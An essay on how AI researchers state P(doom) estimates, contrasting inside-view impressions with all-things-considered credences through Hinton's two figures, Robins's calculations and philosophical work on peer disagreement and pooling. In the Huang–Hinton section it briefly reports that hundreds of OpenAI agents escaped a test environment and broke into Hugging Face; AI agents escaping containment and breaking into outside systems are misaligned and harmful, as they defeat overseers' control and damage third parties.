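# Which AI risk estimate a researcher should state: the inside-view impression or the all-things-considered credence

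## What are the two numbers, and how can one person hold both?

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called P(doom). Estimates range from less than 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). A few people give two estimates. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gave more than 50% based on his own reasoning, and 10 to 20% after taking into account the people who disagree with him.

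Whether two figures from one person contradict each other depends on what the percentages measure. Each expresses a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A credence is different from a frequency. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before their sixth birthday, and anyone could check him by repeating the sums. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of P(doom), opens with Graunt to draw this contrast. There are no such records of civilisations that built advanced AI. Someone who gives 20% is reporting how strongly they believe something on evidence that others read differently. Because no one can settle the matter by counting, what the others think is evidence too.

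*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, gives the example of Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived. Suppose she got to 0.5 from a tracking page that shows the van due in her street some time today. If her housemate tells her that he heard the doorbell at noon, Amy can weigh that reason. She can ask whether it might have been next door's bell, and perhaps go up to 0.7. But suppose he tells her only that he is 90% sure, and leaves before she can ask why. She has then learned only that a fairly sensible person in the same house is confident, and if she goes up to 0.7 because of that, she is deferring to him.

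Michael Aird made the same distinction in a September 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. An independent impression, Aird's term for what others call an inside-view impression, is the credence a person would have if they gave no weight to disagreement as such. It can take account of other people's reasons, as far as the person knows them, but not the mere fact that those people hold the view. The all-things-considered credence also takes account of that fact and of how trustworthy those people seem on the question. So Amy's impression moves to 0.7 in the doorbell version, while in the other version it stays at 0.5 and only her all-things-considered credence moves.

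Amy has only one belief about the package, her all-things-considered credence, and it alone guides her bets. If she were ready to bet at both numbers, she would lose money whatever happened, because she would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the package has come, then sell the same ticket for 50p. Her impression is what she would think if she set some of her evidence aside. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives a case with the same structure. After long discussion, Adam has a credence of 0.8 that a tree is an oak, while Beatrice, his epistemic peer (about as well informed and as reliable on the question as he is), has 0.4. Lewis thinks that both should settle on 0.6. Many philosophers dispute this, but the distinction between impression and credence holds whoever is right. If Adam follows Lewis, he can truthfully report that his impression is 0.8 and that he believes 0.6.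 A reader commenting under *In defence of epistemic modesty* compared this with an optical illusion in which lines still look unequal to a viewer who knows they are the same length.

### Where the distinction comes from

The names are recent and came out of blog comments. Nelson (2008), in *Comment on 'Conformity questions'*, remarked on the group blog Overcoming Bias that there was no accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others". In *Naming beliefs*, a post dated the same day, 12 April 2008, the programmer Hal Finney suggested that this kind of belief was arguably the more useful one to know, even for majoritarians, who make a policy of adopting the majority's opinion (Finney, 2008). He asked readers for a name. According to the EA Forum entry *Independent impression*, Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression" and Anna Salamon seconded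 it, while the economist Robin Hanson offered "independent belief" and "first impression". The thread ended without agreement.

A year later, Salamon and Steve Rayhawk urged readers of the forum LessWrong to keep "individual impressions" separate from beliefs. Their version was stricter than Aird's later one because it admitted only evidence that people had verified for themselves. Hanson liked the proposal but saw a difficulty in deciding whether a fact that someone has just looked up in an encyclopedia, or dimly remembers looking up years ago, is part of their impression or a belief taken from somebody else.

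His difficulty applies fairly strongly to AI, where hardly anyone has checked more than a small part of the evidence themselves. A researcher whose impression of the danger rests on published test results is trusting the people who ran the tests. Aird's wording works better here than the 2009 wording, provided it is read as relative to a question. A researcher who takes a laboratory's word for a test score is deferring about the score, and defers about catastrophe only if they also change their estimate because the laboratory's staff are worried or calm. The distinction is still blurred, because most people in the field got their whole picture of the problem from a few writers, which makes their impressions less independent than the name suggests.

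The idea was then mostly unused until 2017, when Katja Grace, who writes about AI forecasting, published posts that applied it. In one she asked whether people should keep separate track records for their impressions and their beliefs. Her reason was that a track record helps others decide how much weight to give a source, and a good record of beliefs may only show that someone is good at choosing whom to copy. The same year Lewis, apparently unaware of the earlier terms, distinguished "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered". Claire Zabel commented on his essay that she had usually heard people call the two "impressions" and "beliefs", and that most reasonable, intelligent people she knew had never explicitly thought about the difference. In a 2021 post, Aird, who claimed no originality, gave the pair a short definition that people could link to.

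### Three corrections that people run together

A person may make several corrections to a rough calculation before settling on a credence. People often describe all of these corrections as taking "the outside view", which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from deference.

One way to correct an estimate is to use a reference class, which means looking up how similar cases turned out. This is the older meaning of "outside view", for which EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 1993 article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo. A forecaster who takes the inside view instead predicts from the details of the case. Someone who expects to finish a book in six months can raise that estimate without consulting anybody, by recalling that their last three books each took two years.

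Another correction accounts for doubt about one's own model. Suppose a researcher multiplies the probabilities in a chain of steps and gets a 40% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the chain leaves out something important, and that if it does, the figure should be nearer 5%. Her corrected number is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5%, or 33%. This correction, too, uses nobody else's opinion. It could also raise the number, if she thought the missing steps were mostly further ways for things to go wrong.

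Deference, the remaining correction, needs a different input: what somebody else believes about this question and how reliable that person seems. Lewis gives an everyday example that mixes the corrections together. A mother plans to bet that Google's share price will fall. Her child could tell her that research finds most day traders make little money, which is a reference class, or that the whole family thinks the bet is a bad idea, which is disagreement and invites deference. The child could also point out that she would be betting against hedge funds with better information. Lewis files this under "outside view", but it is effectively deference to the market, because much of its force comes from well-informed traders having looked at the same share and priced it differently.

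Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, recommended that people stop using the phrase for this reason. He had noticed colleagues using it for reference classes, analogies, trend extrapolation, bias correction and deference, and he wanted them to name the one they meant. He drew this list from memory of conversations, so it is evidence that people used the phrase in these different ways, but little evidence of how common this was. One can also defend the broad usage, because trusting good forecasters means relying on a reference class, the questions they got right. But only deference makes one person's number depend on another's, which matters a great deal when a third person counts how many people agree.

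So reference classes and doubts about one's model belong inside the impression, even though the label "inside view" suggests otherwise. A commenter under Lewis's essay, describing usage at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated three stages: the inside-view model, a "private signal" that adds reference classes and model uncertainty, and a final belief that also reflects the views of peers. Aird's "independent impression" is the private signal. Many people who quote an "inside view" number are giving the estimate from the first-stage model.

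### From 37.5% to 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University when he first published a P(doom), has shown more of his working than almost anyone, so readers can sort his corrections by kind. He began in 2025 with eleven claims compiled by the podcast host Liron Shapira. To reject the case for doom, a person must accept at least one of them, such as that human-level AI is not coming soon or that an AI would not try to take over. Robins gave each claim a probability, combined them, and got about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, and he then multiplied it by three factors.

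| Robins's step in 2025 | Factor | Kind of correction | Running figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven claims combined | none | raw model | 37.5% |
| Past predictions of doom have all failed | 0.75 | reference class | 28.1% |
| Superforecasters expect no catastrophe | 0.2 | deference | 5.6% |
| AI developers and officials act as if there were little danger | 0.6 | deference | 3.4% |

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Robins relied on a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study in which a group recruited for its scepticism put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% on average, a figure that did not represent forecasters in general. The last factor was indirect deference, since Robins inferred what developers and officials believed from the fact that they were not stopping. None of the three factors corrected for doubt about the model itself,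 such as the chance that it used the wrong eleven claims.

So most of the fall came from deference. By the definition above, Robins's impression in 2025 was about 28%, and the opinions of two groups lowered his estimate to 3.38%. He also called his multipliers Bayes factors but applied them to the probability, whereas a Bayes factor multiplies odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6 to 1, and multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.054 to 1, or a probability of 5.1%.

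*His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* is a debate Shapira published with Robins, whose adjusted figure rose from 3% to 8% as the two worked through the list. Shapira was not neutral, but Robins moved because of the arguments, and arguments change the adjusted figure by changing the impression.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in August 2026, Robins (2026) declared his earlier method "completely wrong". His combined figure for the list had risen a little, to 42.22%. He dropped the reference class of failed prophecies because he now thought most of the prophets had been cranks or zealots, whereas the only precedent for leading scientists warning that their own field might end humanity was nuclear weapons. He also dropped the developers and officials, because people may press on with something dangerous if they accept the risk or if rivals would overtake them, and because many developers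 were by then warning of the danger themselves. But someone who lowers an estimate because insiders seem calm has some reason to raise it when they become frightened, so he might have needed to do more than drop them to be consistent.

He kept the superforecasters, and took a weighted average, with 60% on their figure and 40% on his own:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The whole drop from 42.22% to 17.42% therefore comes from deferring to one group. Robins did not defer further because forecasters earn their reputations on short-range questions that resolve, and because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. He admitted that the 60% figure was largely arbitrary.

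The rise from 3.38% to 17.42% came mostly from changes in how he corrected his model's figure, not from growing alarm about AI. With the old corrections, his new model figure would have given 3.8%. With the old model figure, his new corrections would have given 15.5%, because he deferred less to other people and dropped the reference class of failed prophecies. Had he kept the reference class and changed only the deference, his estimate would have been about 11.8%, so more than half of the rise came from deferring less.

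### What P(doom) leaves open

All this assumes that the two numbers concern the same thing, but people use P(doom) for different events, periods and conditions, so two researchers could say 10% and 50% without disagreeing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in 2023 that he saw a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of human extinction as a result of building it. The first figure is higher because it includes outcomes in which people survive. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman appears to use the term for AI killing everyone at any time in the indefinite future, while others stretch it to cover nuclear war and climate change. Some people assume that someone builds superintelligence and others leave that open, and it is often unclear whether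 a figure allows for how governments and companies might respond. A commenter on King's post objects that people end up treating P(doom) as a constant of nature, although human choices could change it a lot.

One person's two numbers can also be estimates of different events or dates. The 0.88% that Robins averaged into his estimate was the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, whereas his own list of claims leads to an AI that takes over and kills everyone. The same forecasters gave 2.4% for 2100. Had he used that, he would have published 18.3%, so the mismatch of dates changes his result by less than one percentage point. The change would be far larger if the two estimates being averaged were both large.

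## What happened when Geoffrey Hinton gave both numbers?

Hinton gave his two figures in a question-and-answer session with METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR published the recording on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He then called 10 to 20% a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". He said people had a good chance of surviving, but had better think very hard about how.

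In his spoken answer, Hinton did not define the outcome, give a date, explain how he got from one number to the other, or list the people whose views he had taken into account. They may have included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and disagree widely. LeCun puts the risk close to zero, while Bengio said in 2023 that he got to around 20%. Bengio's estimate appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a footnote there, Hinton had said earlier in the METR recording that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of the danger, a figure the footnote describes as far too high. Opinions ranging from almost 0 to almost 1 have no obvious middle, and nothing in Hinton's answer suggests a calculation, so his 10 to 20% was probably a rough sense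 of where informed people stood.

### The lower figure in public

Hinton had been more guarded fifteen months earlier, in March 2023, shortly before he left Google. When a CBS interviewer asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he replied that it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say, according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. After the METR session he gave interviewers a number and, judging by press reports, it was always the lower one.

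In December 2024 Hinton appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. The presenter, who knew he had once given a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years, asked whether he had changed his mind. *'Godfather of AI' Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), a blog post that relays the Guardian's account of the broadcast, reports that he answered "Not really, 10 to 20". When the presenter pointed out that this was higher than before, Hinton said "If anything", and explained that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

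In April 2025 Hinton gave CBS the same range, this time for the chance of AI systems becoming much smarter than people and taking control. He began with limits he thought nearly all experts could accept, more than 1% and less than 99%. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he then said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk that the chance was 10 to 20%, and called this a "wild guess". This sounds like a view he had reached himself and then found that Musk shared. Viewers could not tell that ten months earlier he had described the same range as taking everybody's opinion into account.

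On another occasion, Hinton estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* He told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his were a "wild guess" because there was too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

The next month he answered a question about a much shorter period. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A day later Victoria Derbyshire, presenting BBC *Newsnight*, asked Hinton whether he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was greater than 10%. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". When she repeated this back, he said yes.

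Taken literally, Hinton's *Newsnight* answer of 10% within a decade is a more alarming estimate than the one he gave on the radio, even though 10% is the bottom of his usual range. If the 10 to 20% still covered 30 years and the danger were spread evenly over them, each decade would carry a risk of about 3.5 to 7%. A 10% risk per decade comes to 27% over three decades. The answers could still be consistent if Hinton thinks that most of the danger falls in the years when AI first overtakes people. But Derbyshire suggested the 10%, and Hinton only accepted it as reasonable. He also twice called his figure a wild guess, so he is probably not adjusting it for the length of the period. I would not infer from these interviews that his estimate went up or down between 2024 and 2026.

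### Huang's complaint and Hinton's answer

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train their systems. On 23 September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein asked him on a podcast about Hinton's estimate. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang said, and added that a number does not become scientific because a scientist came up with it. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports Huang's argument that such talk does harm, for instance by scaring young people out of going to college because they expect AI to take their jobs. Huang also thought that people who predict doom had a horrible record, and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

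Hinton replied in an interview with Leyland Cecco, which the Guardian published on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes his comparison with a bus that nobody would board if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* gives a fuller version, in which he adds, "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." On his record, he said that people had recently dismissed rogue AI agents that talk to each other as science fiction, and that this had now happened. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

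Hinton had called the number a wild guess a month before Huang called it unscientific, so they agree that nobody has calculated it. They disagree about whether a person should state such a number at all. Huang's point about past predictions is weak against this estimate, because someone who gives catastrophe a 10 to 20% chance over several decades thinks it will probably not happen, and certainly does not expect it to have happened by 2026. Hinton's example of the rogue agents is not much stronger, because it counts against people who called the whole subject science fiction but does little to show that the right figure is 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

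Hinton has also answered by pointing to Huang's motives. NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* quotes an interview in which Hinton said that Huang stands to lose money if AI slows down, because he wants to sell more chips. That is a good reason to check what Huang says, but it doesn't affect whether his complaint about the number is right.

The bus comparison works as well at 10% as at 50%, because nobody would board either bus. If Hinton only wants people to see that the risk is serious, he loses little by leaving out his higher figure. But the difference matters to anyone deciding how much to give up to avoid the danger. A government that spends in proportion to the risk would spend two and a half times as much at 50% as at 20%, and five times as much as at 10%.

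By his own account in 2024, Hinton arrived at the number Huang attacked because other people thought the risk was smaller than he did. If he hoped a modest figure would protect him from the charge of alarmism, it did not work on Huang. But Huang is only one critic, and his company profits from selling AI chips.

### What other people did with the two figures

Journalists understandably tend to report only the 10 to 20%, since that is the figure Hinton gives them, but they describe the risk differently. Constantin describes the figure as the chance that AI wipes out humanity "in the coming decades", while Scribner describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. NDTV lists Hinton among people who see a 10 to 20% chance of humanity's end within the next decade, combining his usual range with the period from the *Newsnight* question. A reader who compared these reports could easily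 conclude that he had changed his mind, when only the description of the event had changed.

Yudkowsky and Soares's website does the opposite and gives only Hinton's higher number. It quotes him as saying "I actually think the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent", ending with a full stop where Hinton went on to explain why he does not say so. The introduction to the quotation fairly describes the figure as one of his personal estimates, but the page omits both the 10 to 20% and his preference for stating a lower number. There was room for both figures, since the same page gives two for Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky and Soares also knew of the recording, since their footnote about Yudkowsky's confidence refers to an earlier part of it. The omission helps their book's case that leading scientists expect disaster. However, in another note on the page they argue that even a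 5% chance should cause extreme alarm, and by that standard the lower figure would have served nearly as well.

Wikipedia's table of P(doom) estimates covers nearly 40 people, and Hinton is the only one with two labelled figures, 10 to 20% as "all-things-considered" and more than 50% as "independent impression". This is the most complete short record of what he said, but the labels come from the forum discussions of the 2000s and 2010s, and Hinton used neither in his answer. Calling the lower figure all-things-considered implies that it is what he believes after weighing other people's opinions, which his words do not quite establish.

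Hinton gave both figures in June 2024, one straight after the other. The worst misreading of them is in *What Are the Odds?*, a newsletter issue of January 2026, which presents them as a change of mind. It describes Hinton as giving a roughly 50% chance of AI taking over when he left Google in 2023, then "recalibrating" to 10 to 20% about eighteen months later, in his December interview with the BBC. It says the lower number suggests that he thinks the field is responding to the warnings. Because he had already given both numbers together, the difference between them is not evidence that he had grown more optimistic.

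The blog post about the *Today* interview compares the same 10 to 20% with the earlier 10%, and so presents it as a rise and as bad news for humans. The two writers therefore used one broadcast as evidence for opposite claims, that Hinton was more worried and that he was less worried. Neither mentions that Hinton had given METR the same range six months earlier. Hinton added to the confusion by answering "Not really" and then agreeing that the number might have gone up.

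### Two readings of one sentence

"I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less" can mean two things, and they differ on what Hinton believes.

Hinton may have been reporting a belief that he had already revised. If so, more than 50% would be his inside-view impression, and he would have come down to 10 to 20% because he knows that other informed people see less danger. He would not say 50% because, all things considered, he does not believe it. The reason he gave fits this well, since people who defer revise their beliefs when others disagree. His remark about taking everybody's opinion into account fits too. He would be in the same position as Adam in Lewis's oak tree example, although Hinton would have moved much further than Adam and given other people's opinions more weight than his own.

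Or he may believe that the risk is more than 50% and have a reason for not saying so. His wording fits this too, since he said "I actually think" about the higher figure, in the present tense, and contrasted it with what he says. The 10 to 20% would then be his account of where informed opinion lies, not his own view. That could be strategic softening, if he expects an audience to dismiss him at 50%. It could also be professional modesty, if he thinks a scientist speaking to the public should pass on the balance of opinion and keep a minority view to himself. In the METR answer he mentioned only that others disagree, not how an audience might react.

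Everyday remarks can be ambiguous in the same way. A doctor might tell a friend, "I think it's appendicitis, but I haven't put that in the notes because my colleagues think it isn't." She may have come to doubt her diagnosis, or she may be just as sure as before but unwilling to contradict her colleagues in writing. To find out which, the friend would have to ask her or see whether she books an operating theatre.

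In later interviews, Hinton seemed to be stating a belief when he told CBS that he happened to agree with Musk, but choosing a message when he told the Guardian that the point of giving numbers is to say that the risk is serious. People also state sincere estimates to make a point, though, so telling the two apart would take other evidence, such as what he does in private.

Which reading is right also affects who has misreported him. If he had revised his belief, Yudkowsky and Soares's website credits him with an estimate he does not hold, and Wikipedia's labels are correct. If he had not, the website gives his real opinion, and for two years newspapers and broadcasters have been repeating a number that he gave out himself but thinks is too low.

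## Should a researcher's belief move because others disagree?

If Hinton did lower his belief from more than 50% to 10 to 20%, he did it because other informed people see less danger. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether that is a good reason, usually starting from cases much simpler than AI. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill who can all see the total and have agreed on a 20% tip. One of them works out in his head that each person owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have split bills for years, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired or drunk. Christensen thinks the first diner should now be roughly as confident in $45 as in $43.

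Similarly, he thinks that if two weather forecasters with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, both should move toward the other's estimate. *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* calls views of this kind Conciliatory, and views that let people mostly keep their confidence Steadfast. Almost everyone is conciliatory about restaurant bills, so the dispute is about harder questions that can't be settled with a calculator.

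### Why a peer's answer might count as much as one's own

A diner who has checked his sum and got $43 may feel that his friend's different answer is itself evidence that she slipped this time. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes what happens to someone who regularly reasons this way. Two friends judge a long series of close horse races without learning the results, and each starts out thinking the other is equally good at it. If one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements she will be almost certain that she has the better record and is the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, because all she has done is compare her answers with her friend's. He concludes that she should have given her friend's answers the same weight as her own, and calls this the equal weight view.

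His exact rule is more flexible than splitting the difference. Before thinking a question through, a person can estimate how likely she is to be right if she and her friend disagree about it in these circumstances. That probability should be her confidence once they do disagree. If she already thought that her friend makes 80% of the mistakes when they disagree in hot weather, then on a hot day she should be 80% confident that the friend is wrong. The rule also lets a diner stay confident when he calculates $28 for a modest dinner and his friend calculates $280, because he would have expected the person with the absurd answer to be the one who slipped. The rule is less help to a researcher who finds LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% absurd, since LeCun presumably thinks the same of 50%.

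Another argument for moving is accuracy. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so a lower score is better. If the tree is an oak, Adam's 0.8 scores 0.04 and Beatrice's 0.4 scores 0.36, an average of 0.20, while the midpoint of 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the midpoint scores 0.36. Either way, splitting the difference beats picking one of the two estimates at random by 0.04 on average. The gain is always the square of half the gap, so for estimates of 50% and 5% it is about 0.05. But if Adam has good reason to think he is the better judge of trees, he isn't choosing at random, and he may do better by moving less.

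If two people disagree and think their estimates are equally well supported, it seems hard to justify acting on only one of them. Christensen considers two doctors who have discussed a dangerously ill patient as thoroughly as they can. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident in it. It would be strange for the first doctor to say that his colleague's figure has just as much support as his own and then order the treatment anyway. A researcher would be in the same position if she wanted governments to accept large costs because the risk of catastrophe is 50%, but also thought that 5% was equally well supported.

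Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that both sides of a disagreement can sometimes keep their credences. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.7, another has slightly less, and each has always accepted that the other's figure would be reasonable on the evidence they share. Kelly sees no reason for either to move. He argues that a defender of equal weight can deny this only by holding that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, which is a very strong claim. Kelly's example is persuasive when the gap is as narrow as this, but Christensen's doctors are persuasive when it is wide. Because the evidence about AI is so thin, two researchers at 10% and 12% can probably both keep their estimates, but two at 5% and 50% can't.

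### What Aumann's theorem requires

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to settle the question in favour of moving. Suppose two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and each updates on private information by Bayes' rule. If their resulting probabilities for an event are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if neither tells the other their private information.

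Updating on other people's estimates works because each estimate is evidence of what that person has seen. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney in which two people estimate the probability that two hidden coins both landed heads, and each is told how one of the coins landed. If both coins are heads, each person says 1/2. Each then knows that the other's coin is heads, because someone told "tails" would have said 0, so both move to 1. If the second coin is tails instead, the second person says 0, and the first drops from 1/2 to 0. They end up agreeing in both cases, but not on the average of their first estimates. Lewis concedes that for this sort of reason straight averaging is not quite the right rule for peers, though he expects a better rule to give roughly the same results.

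Researchers who disagree about AI don't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. They are not perfect reasoners, and there is little sign that they began with the same prior. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post written independently of Lewis's essay, takes as its most basic case a peer who shares one's prior, which is a lot to assume about Hinton and LeCun. Researchers' credences also aren't common knowledge if they announce numbers they don't quite believe. Someone who hears Hinton say 10 to 20% can't tell from that alone whether it is his credence. So the theorem doesn't tell a researcher how far to move, but it does imply that different evidence alone can't explain a lasting disagreement. If two people know each other's numbers and still differ, they started from different assumptions, at least one of them is reasoning badly, or they don't trust each other to be sincere and rational.

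### Kelly's objection: what happens to the evidence?

Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is evidence, but he thinks that on the equal weight view it overrides all the other evidence. Suppose two people study the same material, and one gives a hypothesis 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. The material supports 0.2, and the second person saw this. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that the person at 0.8 should come down a long way, and he thinks it plausible that the person at 0.2 should go up a little. But he finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. Similarly, someone who notices that two of their own beliefs conflict doesn't have to give up both, and can keep the one with better support.

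Kelly then considers two people who both misread the evidence. It supports 0.3, but one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, and they split the difference at 0.8. If only opinions count, 0.8 is what they should believe, and they have made a bad estimate reasonable by averaging it with another bad estimate. A defender could say that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient, and that people must also have read the evidence correctly. Kelly replies that in the earlier case this would make one person's 0.5 reasonable and the other's unreasonable, although by then both have the same evidence and the same credence. In place of the equal weight view, he proposes the total evidence view, on which people should respond to both the original evidence and the opinions.

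The best reply is that people who disagree can't tell which of them has read the evidence correctly. The person at 0.8 is also convinced that the evidence supports him. Elga argues that comparing verdicts gives no sign of who judged better, even when one person has judged much better. Lewis adds that Adam's 0.8 already reflects all his reasons, so if Adam averages with Beatrice and then adjusts the result towards his own reading of the leaves, he counts those reasons twice.

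Kelly seems right that a group can't make a badly founded belief well founded by averaging. But his point gives a researcher limited help in deciding what to believe, because she would feel just as sure of her reading of the evidence if it were wrong. His point helps her more when the others have not studied the same evidence. AI researchers who answer a survey question about human extinction may have thought about it for only a few minutes, and someone who has spent years on the arguments has no strong reason to treat each of them as her equal.

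### Applying the view to itself

Many good philosophers reject the equal weight view, so by its own standard, anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it. Weatherson (2013) presses this objection in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) reports that the conciliatory view has received largely negative attention from philosophers. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said he was significantly less confident in his view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but suspected he was still a bit more confident than the view allows.

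Lewis offers what he calls incomplete defences of modesty. One is that the critics may be defending a person's right to stand firm, without claiming that people who stand firm are more accurate. Another is that theories often run into trouble when applied to themselves. Someone who gives peers only a little weight would face the same problem, since others will disagree about how much weight to give. The view that disagreement never matters avoids this problem most easily, but hardly anybody believes it. Lewis ends up recommending modesty about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant.

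The objection may be a serious problem for the equal weight view as a complete theory of rational belief, but it is a much weaker reason for a researcher at 50% to stay there. If she splits her confidence between moving halfway toward the others' estimate and not moving, she should still move some of the way.

### Lewis against Yudkowsky on modesty

Lewis's strong version of modesty says people should give their own conviction no more weight than any one peer's. His rough rule is to find the group most likely to be expert on a question and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer. Lewis posted his essay on the EA Forum on 29 October 2017, one day after Yudkowsky posted the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book against what Yudkowsky called modest epistemology.

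Yudkowsky argued that people can often predict where experts will go wrong by looking at what experts are rewarded for. For example, he had agreed with some economists that the Bank of Japan, whose officials did not personally bear the losses from a weak economy, was creating far too little money. He took Japan's improvement after the bank changed course as support. He also described filling his home with LED bulbs to treat his partner's winter depression when an ordinary light box hadn't helped, because he doubted that researchers had properly tested much brighter light. He advised spending most of one's effort on the problem itself, and using bets and experiments to find out how far to trust one's own judgement.

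Lewis replies by asking, "How are you better?" Showing that experts have biases isn't enough, because the critic may have the same biases and know less. He looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and thought they were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. He compared them to venture capitalists, whose few big successes make up for many failures. He calls this an impression and gives no count. Yudkowsky's two examples are also weak evidence, since he chose them himself. Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, and a commenter who had read it also warned readers not to assume that Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version.

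Both would agree that it matters whether a field has a settled view. Leading AI researchers' estimates differ by a factor of thousands, so Hinton is not an outsider disputing a consensus. Picking a side in an argument between experts is easier to defend than opposing all of them, as Yudkowsky pointed out about the Bank of Japan. But Lewis answers that if years of study leave the experts divided, one more person joining a side hardly changes the balance, even if that person is oneself.

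Lewis suggests that anyone who thinks they have an argument the experts have missed should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds. The main arguments for AI risk have been public for years, and LeCun has heard them and still puts the risk close to zero, so a researcher who finds them overwhelming should suspect that they are weaker than they seem to her. How much she should discount them depends on how seriously she thinks the sceptics have considered them.

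### Two ways of averaging, and how far apart they are

A researcher who decides to move still needs a rule for how far. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, giving each a weight:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , where the weights add up to 1.

Log-odds pooling first turns each probability into odds, p / (1 − p), and averages the logarithms of those:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) + …

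In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly severe and permanent, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%. Suppose a researcher whose own impression is 50% pools it with that 5% and ends up at 15%, the middle of Hinton's public range. Working backwards shows how much weight she must have given herself. With linear pooling,

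0.15 = w × 0.50 + (1 − w) × 0.05, so w = 0.10 / 0.45, or about 22%.

With log-odds pooling, 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −2.94 and 15% becomes −1.73, so

−1.73 = w × 0 + (1 − w) × (−2.94), which gives w = 41%.

| Adjusted figure | Weight on own 50%, linear | Weight on own 50%, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 15% | 22% | 41% |
| 20% | 33% | 53% |

Someone who moved from 50% to 20% might have given the field twice as much weight as herself, or slightly less, depending on the rule she used to combine the two views. The result also depends on how she summarizes the field's answers. The mean answer in the same survey was 14.4%, because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. A researcher who ignored her own opinion and adopted that mean would also land inside Hinton's range.

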